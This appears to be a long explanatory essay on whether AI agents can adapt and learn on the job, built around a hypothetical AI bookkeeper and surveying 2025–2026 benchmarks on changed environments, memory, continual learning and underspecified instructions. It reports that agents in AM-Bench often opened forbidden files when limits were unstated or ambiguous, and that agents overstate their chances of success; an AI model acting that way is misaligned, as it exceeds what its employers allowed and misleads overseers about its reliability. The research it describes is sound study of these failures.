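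The choice of changes matters more. AGNI kept only changes that make the original solution fail, and the researchers also sampled the test sets by how much each change had reduced two other models' performance. The typical software update would therefore lower performance by much less than the 30.7-point average on the first set. Still, GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated 72% of the changes at least four out of five for whether they could plausibly occur in real use.

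These tests also differ from a change of software halfway through the month, because AGNI alters the environment before the agent starts. The agent's mistaken assumption comes from its training, and it never sees the old conditions in that run. The steps of adaptation are the same, but the agent has no earlier work to reconsider or repair.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) does change the rules midway, and it tests some later models. An agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or cybersecurity and picks one of four responses of increasing strength for each. A hidden rule determines the best response from a few of the facts in each case, and the agent can make up cases to test its ideas about the rule. Then, without notice, one fact stops mattering, another starts to matter, and the effect of a third reverses.

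Scores run from 0 for random choices to 100 for perfect ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. Six of the eight models had learned enough for a drop to show, and their scores fell by 26.9 points on average immediately after the change. By the end, each of them was still between 7 and 19 points below its earlier level. In 36.3% of the episodes that Wang and colleagues could compare, the agent described the rule the same way before and after the change. Agents were better at spotting that a different fact mattered than at spotting that a familiar one now had the opposite effect.

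But removing the change raised overall scores by only 6.2 points on average, and by almost nothing for GPT-6 Sol, so much of the difficulty was in learning the rule in the first place. The test also deleted past cases and choices from the agent's view, and restoring them raised scores by 9.4 points on average. Forcing agents to run more experiments didn't help, so they probably needed to run better ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the size of the gap for those models is still unknown.

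Singh and colleagues have no human comparison either, and an experienced system administrator might also lose time to a stray character or an odd encoding. Simpler tests do compare people with models, with mixed results. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 517 people and five models explored small grid worlds. In one type of task, a rule then changed and they had to say when. People did better than all five models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People often reset the world and replayed similar actions, which is a good way to test a rule. The models rarely did this, and often kept relying on an old rule despite evidence against it. However, the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents an attentive person and is higher than the average participant's. Each model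 had only one attempt.

Psychologists have long used a card game to test the same ability. The player sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only whether each choice was right, and has to work out the new rule whenever it switches. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that every model tested did much worse than people. Less than a year later, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that the best models matched or beat a group of 11 people when the cards were presented as text, though models were less reliable with pictures. So current models can drop an old rule when there are only three or four candidates for the new one. At work, nobody has a list of what might change, which makes it much harder to identify what has changed.

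### A year of changes

Over a long job, even a fairly high recovery rate leads to frequent failures. Suppose there is a 5% chance each working day of a change that breaks something, which gives 12 or 13 such changes a year. Suppose also that the agent recovers from 75% of them, about as often as GPT-5.5 succeeded on the changed tasks in the first test set. The chance of an unrecovered change on any given day is then 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%. The chance of getting through 250 working days without one is

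(1 − 0.05 × 0.25)^250 ≈ 4%

If the agent recovers from 98% of changes, the same calculation gives it about a 78% chance of a clean year. For a 95% chance, it would need to recover from about 99.6%.

This calculation assumes that changes and recoveries are independent from one day to the next, but the same workplace may keep producing the same kind of change. In the extreme case, an agent always recovers at three-quarters of firms and never at the rest. Its average recovery rate is still 75%, and its chance of a clean year at a random firm is also 75%, which is higher than the formula predicts. An agent that remembers how it solved a problem would also do better than predicted.

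The time to the first unrecovered change is a harsh measure of any worker, because competent people also get stuck, and what usually matters is how soon they or somebody else fixes the problem. At 75% recovery, the agent in the example fails to recover about three times a year. If each failure takes a day to fix, the firm loses about three working days, but if each goes unnoticed for 20 days, the books are unreliable for about a quarter of the year. An agent would score the same in both cases if only the time to its first failure counted.

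Time to recovery is therefore a fairer measure. Wibowo and colleagues include it in their proposed score for adaptation, along with how much performance the system regains and its final performance, and they report the immediate drop separately. One exception is damage that nobody can undo. If the bookkeeper sends a large payment to a fraudster, returning to normal within the hour doesn't help much.

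### Can a system tell when it is out of its depth?

An agent that can't recover could still limit the damage by stopping or asking for help, if it could detect that it was in trouble. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that developers should aim for this, since no training can cover everything that might happen. In an experiment he describes, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. They then added various detectors meant to recognise the unfamiliar situation and call for help. Moving the coin changes the picture only slightly, even though it completely changes what the agent should do, and several elaborate detectors did no better than asking for help at random. The most successful methods were simple, such as asking for help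 when the agent had no strong preference among its possible moves.

Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, studied warning signals for language-model agents. They didn't rely only on what an agent says about its own confidence. They fitted estimators to records of past runs, using signs of uncertainty in the model's text and the results of simple checks, such as whether a tool call worked. The basic calculation is

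log-odds of success given the evidence = log-odds beforehand + Σ log [p(evidence | success) / p(evidence | failure)]

where the sum adds up the separate pieces of evidence. Suppose that half of all runs succeed, and that 90% of successful runs but only 45% of failed ones pass a certain check. A pass doubles the odds of success and raises its probability from 50% to 67%. A failed check lowers it to 15%. The sum is exact only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the run succeeded. Steps in the same run often repeat the same information, so one version of the method also scales down the evidence from earlier steps.

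Vazhentsev and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked failed runs above successful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On interactive tasks, such as customer service and using a web browser, the best method scored 0.526 when its training and test runs came from the same setting. The simpler version of the method held up well on another model, harness or dataset within the same field. Under the same changes, the score of logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fell by 0.191 on average.

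The estimators' warning signal was least reliable when the agent's work had changed most. When the estimators moved between tests of web browsing and desktop software, their scores fell by between 0.076 and 0.227. When they moved between simulated household tasks and software engineering, their scores fell almost to zero. The same check can mean something different in another field, so the ratios in the formula no longer apply.

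These experiments used open models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-120B, and the best models of late 2026 may judge their own work more accurately. The problem can also be partly fixed. For the move between web browsing and desktop software, unlabelled runs from the new setting restored much of the loss. For the move between household tasks and software engineering, the simpler method needed 10 to 15 runs with known outcomes before it did better than the model's raw uncertainty. A firm that gives an agent a new kind of work could get those runs by checking the first dozen or so results by hand.

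## Learning a job without task-specific fine-tuning

No training set contains the habits of every firm, so an AI bookkeeper has to learn many of them after it starts work. The ban on task-specific fine-tuning means it has to do this without developers preparing it for each firm.

### What help the condition allows

The condition allows general training, including practice on deliberately altered environments like those of Singh and colleagues. Help with one particular job is harder to judge. A useful test is whether developers would need to start a new project to prepare the agent for a move to another firm. If they would, the arrangement breaks the condition.

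| What the bookkeeper has | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A written briefing | Yes | Any new employee would get one |
| A few worked examples, such as last month's entries | Yes | The controller can supply them in minutes, and the agent must work out the rule behind them |
| Notes that it keeps | Yes | They come from its own work |
| A tool it writes for itself, such as a script that matches payments to invoices | Yes | The agent saw the need and met it |
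| A harness built for this firm's accounts | No | Developers have learned the job and put the procedure into software |
| Weight updates from its own experience | Yes, if one automatic process works at every firm | The system does the learning, and only the place where it stores the result differs |

Some of these answers depend on how much help is given. Developers can brief a model with five worked examples, but if they collect and check five thousand, they have built a training set, even if all the examples fit into the model's input. The controller may correct the bookkeeper's mistakes, as with any employee, but if an engineer rewrites the agent's notes every week, part of the ability comes from the engineer.

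For the milestone, whether help is allowed therefore depends more on who directs the learning than on whether it changes files or weights. *Continual Learning Exam* uses a similar criterion in its scale of learning ability, where the third of five tiers requires an agent to adapt to unfamiliar fields without a new human-designed procedure for each. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* does separate changes to the model from changes to its tools and memory, because they have different drawbacks. Retraining a large model is expensive and can damage other skills, while better tools and notes are cheap but can't take an agent beyond what the fixed model can do with them.

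A system could also learn from its work at thousands of other firms. That would count as general training, as long as nobody chose the data to prepare it for this firm.

### The bookkeeper in its third month

By March, the bookkeeper should have learned some things since January, including that new invoices arrive only in the new program and that the controller wants courier bills under cost of sales. It should know that it entered an estimate in February for a legal bill that hadn't arrived, and that it must now reverse that estimate. It should also have some sense of which entries the controller is likely to query.

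An agent can keep such knowledge in two places. *Continual Learning Exam* writes this as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the harness retains outside them, and e for new experience, such as the results of the agent's actions and any feedback. U is the procedure that turns experience into an updated state. In most current agents θ stays fixed, and all the learning on the job goes into s.

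In-context learning relies on the model's current input. The model computes each new word from everything in that input, so a correction from January can change an entry in March. If the whole history still fits in the input, the bookkeeper has the controller's exact words and the exact size of February's estimate. But the history is lost when the session ends unless the harness saves it, and every model has a maximum input length, called its context window.

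Storage is part of the difficulty. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep intermediate results for each one for use in later steps. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, stores 320 kilobytes per token. If the bookkeeper processes 200,000 tokens a day, sixty working days would need almost 4 terabytes. Newer methods compress these results or skip parts of them. Patel also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that models may do worse when their input is much longer than those they were trained on.

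Many harnesses therefore summarise a long history and continue from the summary. In March, the bookkeeping agent would probably still have the rule about courier bills. It might have lost the amount of the legal estimate, or the reason for an odd entry in January that looked unimportant at the time. The agent also can't easily check a summary once the original is gone. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how a small early error can persist in an agent's working material, so that later results agree with one another but are all wrong.

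External memory keeps the details in files, and the harness retrieves those that seem relevant. Some agents also write skill files, which are instructions for procedures they expect to repeat. A bookkeeper could save a checklist for closing the month and follow it in March. Files can hold far more than the context window, but a note is useless if the harness doesn't retrieve it, and harmful if it is out of date. If the checklist dates from early January, the bookkeeper may go back to using the old program.

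Agents can also get the notes wrong. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the memory files that agents kept while solving accounting problems. Their most common error was leaving out transactions, but they also entered some twice and invented others. One file, kept by Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained a payment labelled "sandwich", a word that appeared nowhere in the conversation. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. An agent doing bookkeeping can avoid much of this risk by looking up amounts in the ledger and using its notes only for rules and reminders.

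Test-time training changes the model, or a trainable memory attached to it, while the system is in use. It constructs an exercise from the material at hand and takes small steps that reduce the model's error on it:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here L measures the error, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Before the March close, for instance, the system could hide the account on each past invoice and practise predicting it. This might teach it patterns that nobody wrote down. But it would also learn January's uncorrected mistakes, and anything it learned would be lost if the harness restored the old weights afterwards.

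### Why new learning can erase old skills

In continual weight updating, the system keeps such changes and adds to them month after month. The bookkeeper would then apply the courier rule without reading it first. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which later training badly damages earlier abilities. Researchers described this problem in neural networks in 1989.

An invented model with only two weights shows how it happens. The model predicts over how many months to spread the cost of a software licence:

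prediction = w₁a + w₂b

For every licence, a is 1, while b is 1 only for licences under a new contract. Ordinary licences should get 1 month and those under the new contract 3. The model starts with weights of (1, 0), which are right for ordinary licences. If it then trains only on the new contract, the error depends equally on both weights, so both rise together until they reach (2, 1). The model now correctly predicts 3 months for the new contract, but it predicts 2 months for ordinary licences instead of 1.

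The weights (1, 2) would have been right for both the old and the new rule. The model forgot the old rule only because its new training included no examples of it. If it also trains on some ordinary licences, it finds the better weights. This remedy is called replay. Other remedies discourage changes to weights that matter for old skills, or leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* reports that one method of this last kind usually matches full retraining while updating less than 1% of the weights.

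Even without forgetting, the system needs a good way to turn a month's experience into an update. Training it to reproduce every word of the record would be wasteful, because most of the record is irrelevant to next month's work. Patel describes an alternative called on-policy self-distillation. The same model plays two parts, a student that sees only the task and a teacher that also has the session's accumulated experience in its input. The student attempts the task, and training reduces

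Σ D(p(next token | task), p(next token | task, experience))

where D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and the sum runs over the tokens of the student's attempt. Suppose the teacher, having read January's correction, gives a 90% probability to putting a courier bill under cost of sales, and the student gives it 30%. Training moves the student towards 90%, until it no longer needs to see the correction.

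This method gives feedback on every token and doesn't need an automatic check of the final result, a check that is rarely available in bookkeeping. But it can only pass on what the teacher has learned. If the bookkeeper misunderstood the controller in January, the misunderstanding goes into the weights, where it is harder to find and remove than in a file.

### Do agents get better with practice?

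To measure learning on the job, researchers have to separate it from what the model could do anyway. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system through the same series of problems in two ways, keeping its experience or starting afresh every time. They then calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25% of the possible improvement.

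The six series included sales forecasting, poker and work on an unfamiliar code base. In one, the agent answered 40 questions about a database that had cryptic labels and listed some prices in cents and others in dollars. It scored higher if it needed fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the table names and the format of some columns changed, so part of what the agent had learned was no longer true.

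The table shows the average gain for three models with different kinds of memory. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites as it works, Mem0 automatically extracts and retrieves memories, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
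| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | not tested | not tested |

Every system improved at least somewhat with experience while its weights stayed fixed. Even the best captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and nobody knows how much of the rest is realistically attainable. Agents learned almost nothing on a series about disease studies, although experts had judged it learnable.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using specialised memory systems. That holds for most of their comparisons, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that difference was within the margin of error. The series were also only tens of problems long. A full history is easiest to keep when the series is this short, and a job such as bookkeeping would eventually produce too much history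 to keep in full.

The researchers also looked separately at the first problem after each change of conditions, where only older knowledge can help, and at later problems, where the agent has had fresh feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried the most knowledge over from one set of conditions to the next, but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing, and its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions. Agents often held on to a wrong early belief even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

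Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, tested whether writing skill files helps agents that already keep their history. They arranged 100 tasks in each of five fields, roughly from easy to hard, and gave the agent feedback after each task. In law, finance and healthcare, they compared three conditions using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Agents that started afresh on each task averaged 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that kept their history and feedback averaged 0.585, and those that also wrote skill files averaged 0.582.

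Skill files made no difference on average because they usually improved short answers with one exact form but lowered scores on open-ended questions, where the agents may have stuck too closely to earlier solutions. In finance, the field closest to bookkeeping, both models did best with skill files, though for GPT-5.3-Codex the lead over plain history was only 0.014. Some of the general improvement may come from learning how the graders wanted answers written. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on exact answers just by keeping its history, which seems too large a jump to reflect medical knowledge alone.

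Experience can also save time without improving the result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents short series of related data-analysis problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh. After a quarter of the time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline they led by only 1.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points higher with experience. The experienced copies of the other four agents, including the stronger Claude Opus 5, finished within a point of the copies that started afresh.

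The experienced agents benefited mostly from producing a working solution sooner. After allowing for that head start and for the quality of the first solution, Qin and colleagues found no remaining advantage for any agent. They also replaced the continuous session with written cards that summarised earlier lessons, and compared relevant cards with cards from an unrelated series. Relevant cards improved the first solution for three of four agents but slowed their later progress. In some runs an agent applied an old lesson too broadly, and very specific cards kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 using a weaker type of forecasting model.

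Most of these comparisons used one run per condition, so the small differences mean little. The narrowing lead is probably informative, because on these problems a strong model that can run experiments for half an hour can rediscover most of what its predecessor found. A model doing bookkeeping can't discover by experiment that the controller wants courier bills under cost of sales, so it should depend more on the information it has kept.

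*Continual Learning Exam* is closest to a real job, but it can't yet show how much agents learn. With one chance to revise after feedback, Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments in each job, and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth assignments it reached. Learning should raise these pass rates, but later assignments are harder, and the agent reached them only in jobs that suited it. The researchers point out that a proper test of learning would also run the same agents with their memory reset before each job. They found that the choice of harness matters a great deal. The same six models completed an average of 28.2% of assignments with one harness and 16.8% with another, though the two harnesses differ in more than their memory.

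### Must the weights change?

In June 2025 Patel called the absence of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, later agreed, while Amodei was more optimistic. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He added that people don't rehearse every program they might need.

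The dilemma leaves out a middle possibility. Training on many programs might teach a model to pick up the next one quickly, in which case the preparation is useful and the model still learns on the job. In a later essay, Patel takes this possibility seriously and makes a stronger case.

Training by trial and error, he now argues, works best where thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task in a simulator. Nobody can rerun a court case or an election campaign a thousand times, so a model has to learn such work from a small amount of real experience. Models learn efficiently from their current input, but that input can't keep growing indefinitely. Storing lessons in the weights compresses them, which may also help the model generalise, but ordinary weight updates need too much data. The code editor Cursor does update a model from use, but it has more than 400 million requests a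 day to train the model on the same thing, which edits programmers accept, while a model learning from one firm's controller might get thirty corrections a month.

Patel also doubts that notes can convey a skill. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone through a series of students, each of whom tries it once and writes down what went wrong for the next to read. The comparison is convincing for the saxophone, but much of bookkeeping consists of rules and facts that people pass on in writing. It applies better to the bookkeeper's sense of which entries will be questioned, though even there a model that has read a great deal about accounting doesn't start as a beginner.

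Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed propose that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents as their "big world hypothesis". Every model is therefore an approximation, and it has to keep changing as the agent meets new parts of the world. An AI bookkeeper that kept learning could specialise in the firm it works for, whereas one that had stopped learning would have to make compromises that suit firms in general. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" odd because he thinks all learning is continual.

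The two men have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, and Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind their algorithm, continual backprop. They aim to build a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, but they are a long way from demonstrating one. Patel suggests that a model might make up for scarce experience by building simulations of its work and practising in them, but the two founders call synthetic data "a big mistake".

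The size of the world is a good reason to expect that some part of the system must keep changing, but that part may not have to be the weights. An agent that revises its files is updating s in the notation above, and that may be enough if the model is good at using the files.

The opposing view, which Patel states fairly, is roughly that a model's speed of learning within a session is what counts, and that this keeps improving. Models need far more examples than people during training, but this doesn't matter because companies pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. If new employees take six months to become useful, a long enough context window could hold six months of work. Good notes would reduce the amount it has to hold, and a new model every few months would correct general weaknesses. The new model wouldn't know the firm, but it could read its predecessor's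 notes, perhaps with better judgement.

Some current failures also have little to do with learning on the job. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the typical system failed more than a third of the first assignments, before it had any experience of the role, even with a chance to revise. Better reasoning might help these systems more than better memory.

An older accounting test gives the critics some support. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the company Penrose Labs had models close a real software firm's books over a year. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of those of human accountants, but their accuracy later fell. However, the models date from 2025, and mistakes carried over from earlier months can make later balances wrong even if an agent remembers everything.

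The 2026 experiments count against the critics' strongest claim, that models with fixed weights can't improve on the job. They also show that memory is still unreliable, since agents keep outdated beliefs and apply old lessons where they don't belong. But none of the experiments compares note-taking with weight updates, so they don't show whether changing the weights would work better. A fair comparison would give the same model the same six months of accounts, once with its full history, once with notes and once with weight updates. It would then test each version on the seventh month's accounts and on bookkeeping skills it hadn't used since the first month.

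### Speed of learning as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of general intelligence. A system with this ability could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They prefer to measure how quickly a system learns, because no list of skills to test could ever be complete and learning speed can be measured on any new task.

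Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation on limited resources. A system that spreads its capacity over every possible task will do worse than one that concentrates on a few. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of these, so in practice people master only a tiny part of what is possible.

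Their proposal, like the milestone, prioritises the ability to learn over existing skills. But their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and succeeded because developers designed and trained it for that one task. Their goal does not specify whether the system or its developers should do the adapting. The milestone bans task-specific fine-tuning, so the system must adapt itself.

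Speed is also an incomplete measure of learning. The agents that Qin and colleagues tested reached good solutions sooner with experience, but most did not end up with better solutions. An AI bookkeeper could learn new software in a day and forget how to account for leases. To judge how well it learns, the firm would need to know how quickly it improves, what level it reaches, and how much of its earlier skill it keeps.

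## Acting on an underspecified goal

An AI bookkeeper that has learned a firm's habits still has to work out what the controller wants this month. The instruction "get the month closed" leaves out details, and the agent can fill in some of them from experience, such as which reports the controller liked last time. Other details are new each month, and the agent doesn't know that some are missing.

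### Gaps in an assignment

The three gaps in an assignment, which concern the intended result, the information needed and the limits on permitted actions, each come in two forms. An instruction is ambiguous if it allows several reasonable readings, and something is missing if the instruction doesn't mention it at all. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, use this scheme to build test tasks. For the bookkeeper, the six combinations might look like this:

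| Gap | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | "Send me the usual reports", at a firm with two usual sets | "Here are the March files", with no word on what to do with them |
| Information needed | "Use the latest card statement", when two carry the same date | The statements are in a system that nobody has mentioned |
| Limits on actions | "Don't open anything confidential", when it's unclear whether payroll counts | Nobody mentions that the auditors are using February's figures, so the agent must not change them |

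The gaps in an underspecified goal that matter most for safety can be the hardest to notice. An AI bookkeeper that can't find the card statements will get stuck and notice the problem, but it can change February's figures without difficulty and without any sign that it has done something wrong.

In all six examples, a fuller version of the assignment exists in somebody's head or files. Some tasks have no fuller version, such as games that come without instructions or work that people judge by taste.

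### Infer, investigate or ask

The agent can act on its best guess of what the controller meant. If she has wanted the same three reports every month, this is quick and usually right. It can investigate, for example by searching old emails for the card statements. This takes time but disturbs nobody, and it works only if somebody wrote the answer down. Or it can ask the controller, which interrupts her and may delay the work.

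A standard result in decision theory is that a question is worth asking when the expected gain from the answer exceeds its cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language-model agents:

net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − expected value of acting now − cost of asking

Suppose the bookkeeper is choosing between two readings of "the usual reports". Acting on the right reading is worth 100, acting on the wrong one costs 50, and asking costs 10. If the agent's preferred reading has probability p of being right, acting at once yields

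100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

At 70% confidence, acting at once has an expected value of 55. If the agent asks, it is certain to get the right reading and ends up with 100 − 10 = 90, which is 35 more. Acting at once is better only if 150p − 50 is more than 90, which requires a confidence p above about 93%.

That threshold depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. If the wrong reading costs 500, perhaps because the agent would pay a supplier twice, it should ask unless it is more than 98% sure. If the mistake costs 50 again but the controller is in a meeting, so a question costs 40, being 73% sure is enough to act without asking. Dong and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of having an agent ask whenever its confidence falls below one fixed level. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the value of each question in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight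 booking and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned methods.

The calculation changes again if the controller can easily correct a mistake. Say the bookkeeper only drafts the reports, and a wrong draft wastes 15 worth of her time before the agent corrects it. At 70% confidence, drafting first yields 100 − 0.3 × 15 = 95.5, which is better than the 90 from asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that makes this comparison. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, the total number of questions and corrections fell, while it rose for every other method. Ordinary reasoning models did not get better at this by thinking longer. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked very little and apparently used the extra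 effort to compose its answer.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of p, and agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Those predictions were about whole tasks, not the reading of an instruction, but the same error here could lead an agent to act when it should ask. If the bookkeeper is 95% sure of its reading, it acts and expects 92.5. If it is right only 70% of the time, it averages 55, when it could have had 90 by asking.

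Extra reasoning doesn't seem to fix this either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that it had virtually no effect on how much agents overestimated their own scores. But an overconfident agent may still be more confident in its good answers than in its bad ones, so *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using stated confidence to rank cases, and treating it as a probability only after recalibration. If the bookkeeper's past readings were right 70% of the time when it claimed 95% certainty, the harness can use 70% in the formula. This correction requires a record of past work and may become inaccurate when the work changes, as happened with the warning signals that Vazhentsev and colleagues studied.

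A worse problem is that the agent can only weigh interpretations of its goal that it has thought of. If the bookkeeper never considers that February's figures might be off limits, it sees no reason to ask about them. Weighing those interpretations more accurately won't help, but a standing rule might, such as checking with the controller before changing any closed month.

The simple rule also doesn't account for when the agent asks. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and then supplied the missing detail at a fixed point in the work. On a set of short tasks, they measured how often an agent succeeded at least once in three tries.

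| When the agent gets the missing detail | Intended result unclear | Data source unclear |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Nearly everything an agent does depends on the intended result, so an answer about it becomes much less useful soon after work begins. Only some steps depend on a particular data source, and the agent may find the source itself while it works. The bookkeeper should therefore ask which reports the controller wants before starting, but can look for the card statements before asking about them. The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on only 5 to 28 task-model pairs for each type of gap.

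Gulati and colleagues also observed whether and when three models from late 2025 chose to ask questions in 300 sessions of longer office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### How agents handle each gap

Huang and colleagues took 48 computer tasks, such as preparing a sales report or scheduling a meeting, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was fully specified, and each of the others had one of the six gaps. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and stay within the task's limits, as set out in the fully specified version, whichever version it had been given.

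| Version of the task | Completed | Within limits | Succeeded | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Result ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Result missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Information ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Information missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
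| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the result was unclear, most agents did nothing forbidden but didn't finish the job. Unclear information had a similar effect and also increased token use, to between 166,000 and 181,000 per run, compared with 107,000 for the full version. Without stated limits, agents finished as often as with the full version but almost always did something forbidden. They also asked for clarification least often in this case, as one would expect if agents ask mainly about gaps that hinder their work.

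An agent's score on clear instructions was a poor guide to its score on unclear ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best of the five models on the full version, but came fourth and fifth on average across the six incomplete versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last on the full version and first when the result was missing. Changing the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw also affected models differently, raising DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points and lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

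An obvious objection to *AM-Bench* is that it scores agents on rules they were never told, gives no answers to their questions, and stops them after 300 seconds.

The complaint about hidden rules is largely right for the 0% result. In the full version of the meeting task, the instructions forbid opening certain private profiles and validation files. The version with missing limits drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction fails, as would a conscientious person. The result is therefore very weak evidence about the agents' judgement, although it shows that an employer can't count on an agent to respect a limit that nobody has stated. The version with ambiguous limits is a fairer test. It still forbids clearly secret material, but describes the private files as if they were useful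 for the job. Agents broke the limits in more than half of those runs.

Agents also score lower because nobody answers their questions. In one task with a missing result, the agent learns where a file is and what it must not open, but not that it should count the file's lines. It should ask, but an agent that stops to ask gets no credit. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by giving each run that contained a question the same agent's average score on the full version. Success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% with the result missing, from 19.4% to 29.1% with information missing, and only from 0% to 3.2% with limits missing. This assumes that every reply is complete and that the agent uses it well. The estimates stay far below 76.5% because most runs contained no question. When the result is missing, the low asking rate is better evidence against the agents than the low success rate,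 since nobody could reliably guess the task.

The time limit made little difference. It cut off 4% to 10% of runs, depending on the version, and even if all of these had succeeded, no incomplete version would have reached 38%. A more serious limitation is that Huang and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

### Harmful and harmless omissions

A good bookkeeper doesn't ask about every missing detail, such as which accounting program to use when the firm has only one. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested which omissions are harmful. They deleted one or two details from a task's instructions and ran agents on it several times. They called an omission critical if the agents always failed, divergent if the agents sometimes succeeded but the outcomes varied, and benign if the agents reached the same successful outcome every time. They also removed cases where the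 deletion had created a different but sensible task. For example, "Find all users" is a clear request even if the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34.

Deleting details from task instructions produced 285 underspecified tasks. In one condition, agents could question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. On 100 tasks that involve many online tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three tries on every task with full instructions, on 47% with details deleted, and on 78% with details deleted but questions allowed. Asking questions therefore recovered more than half of the loss.

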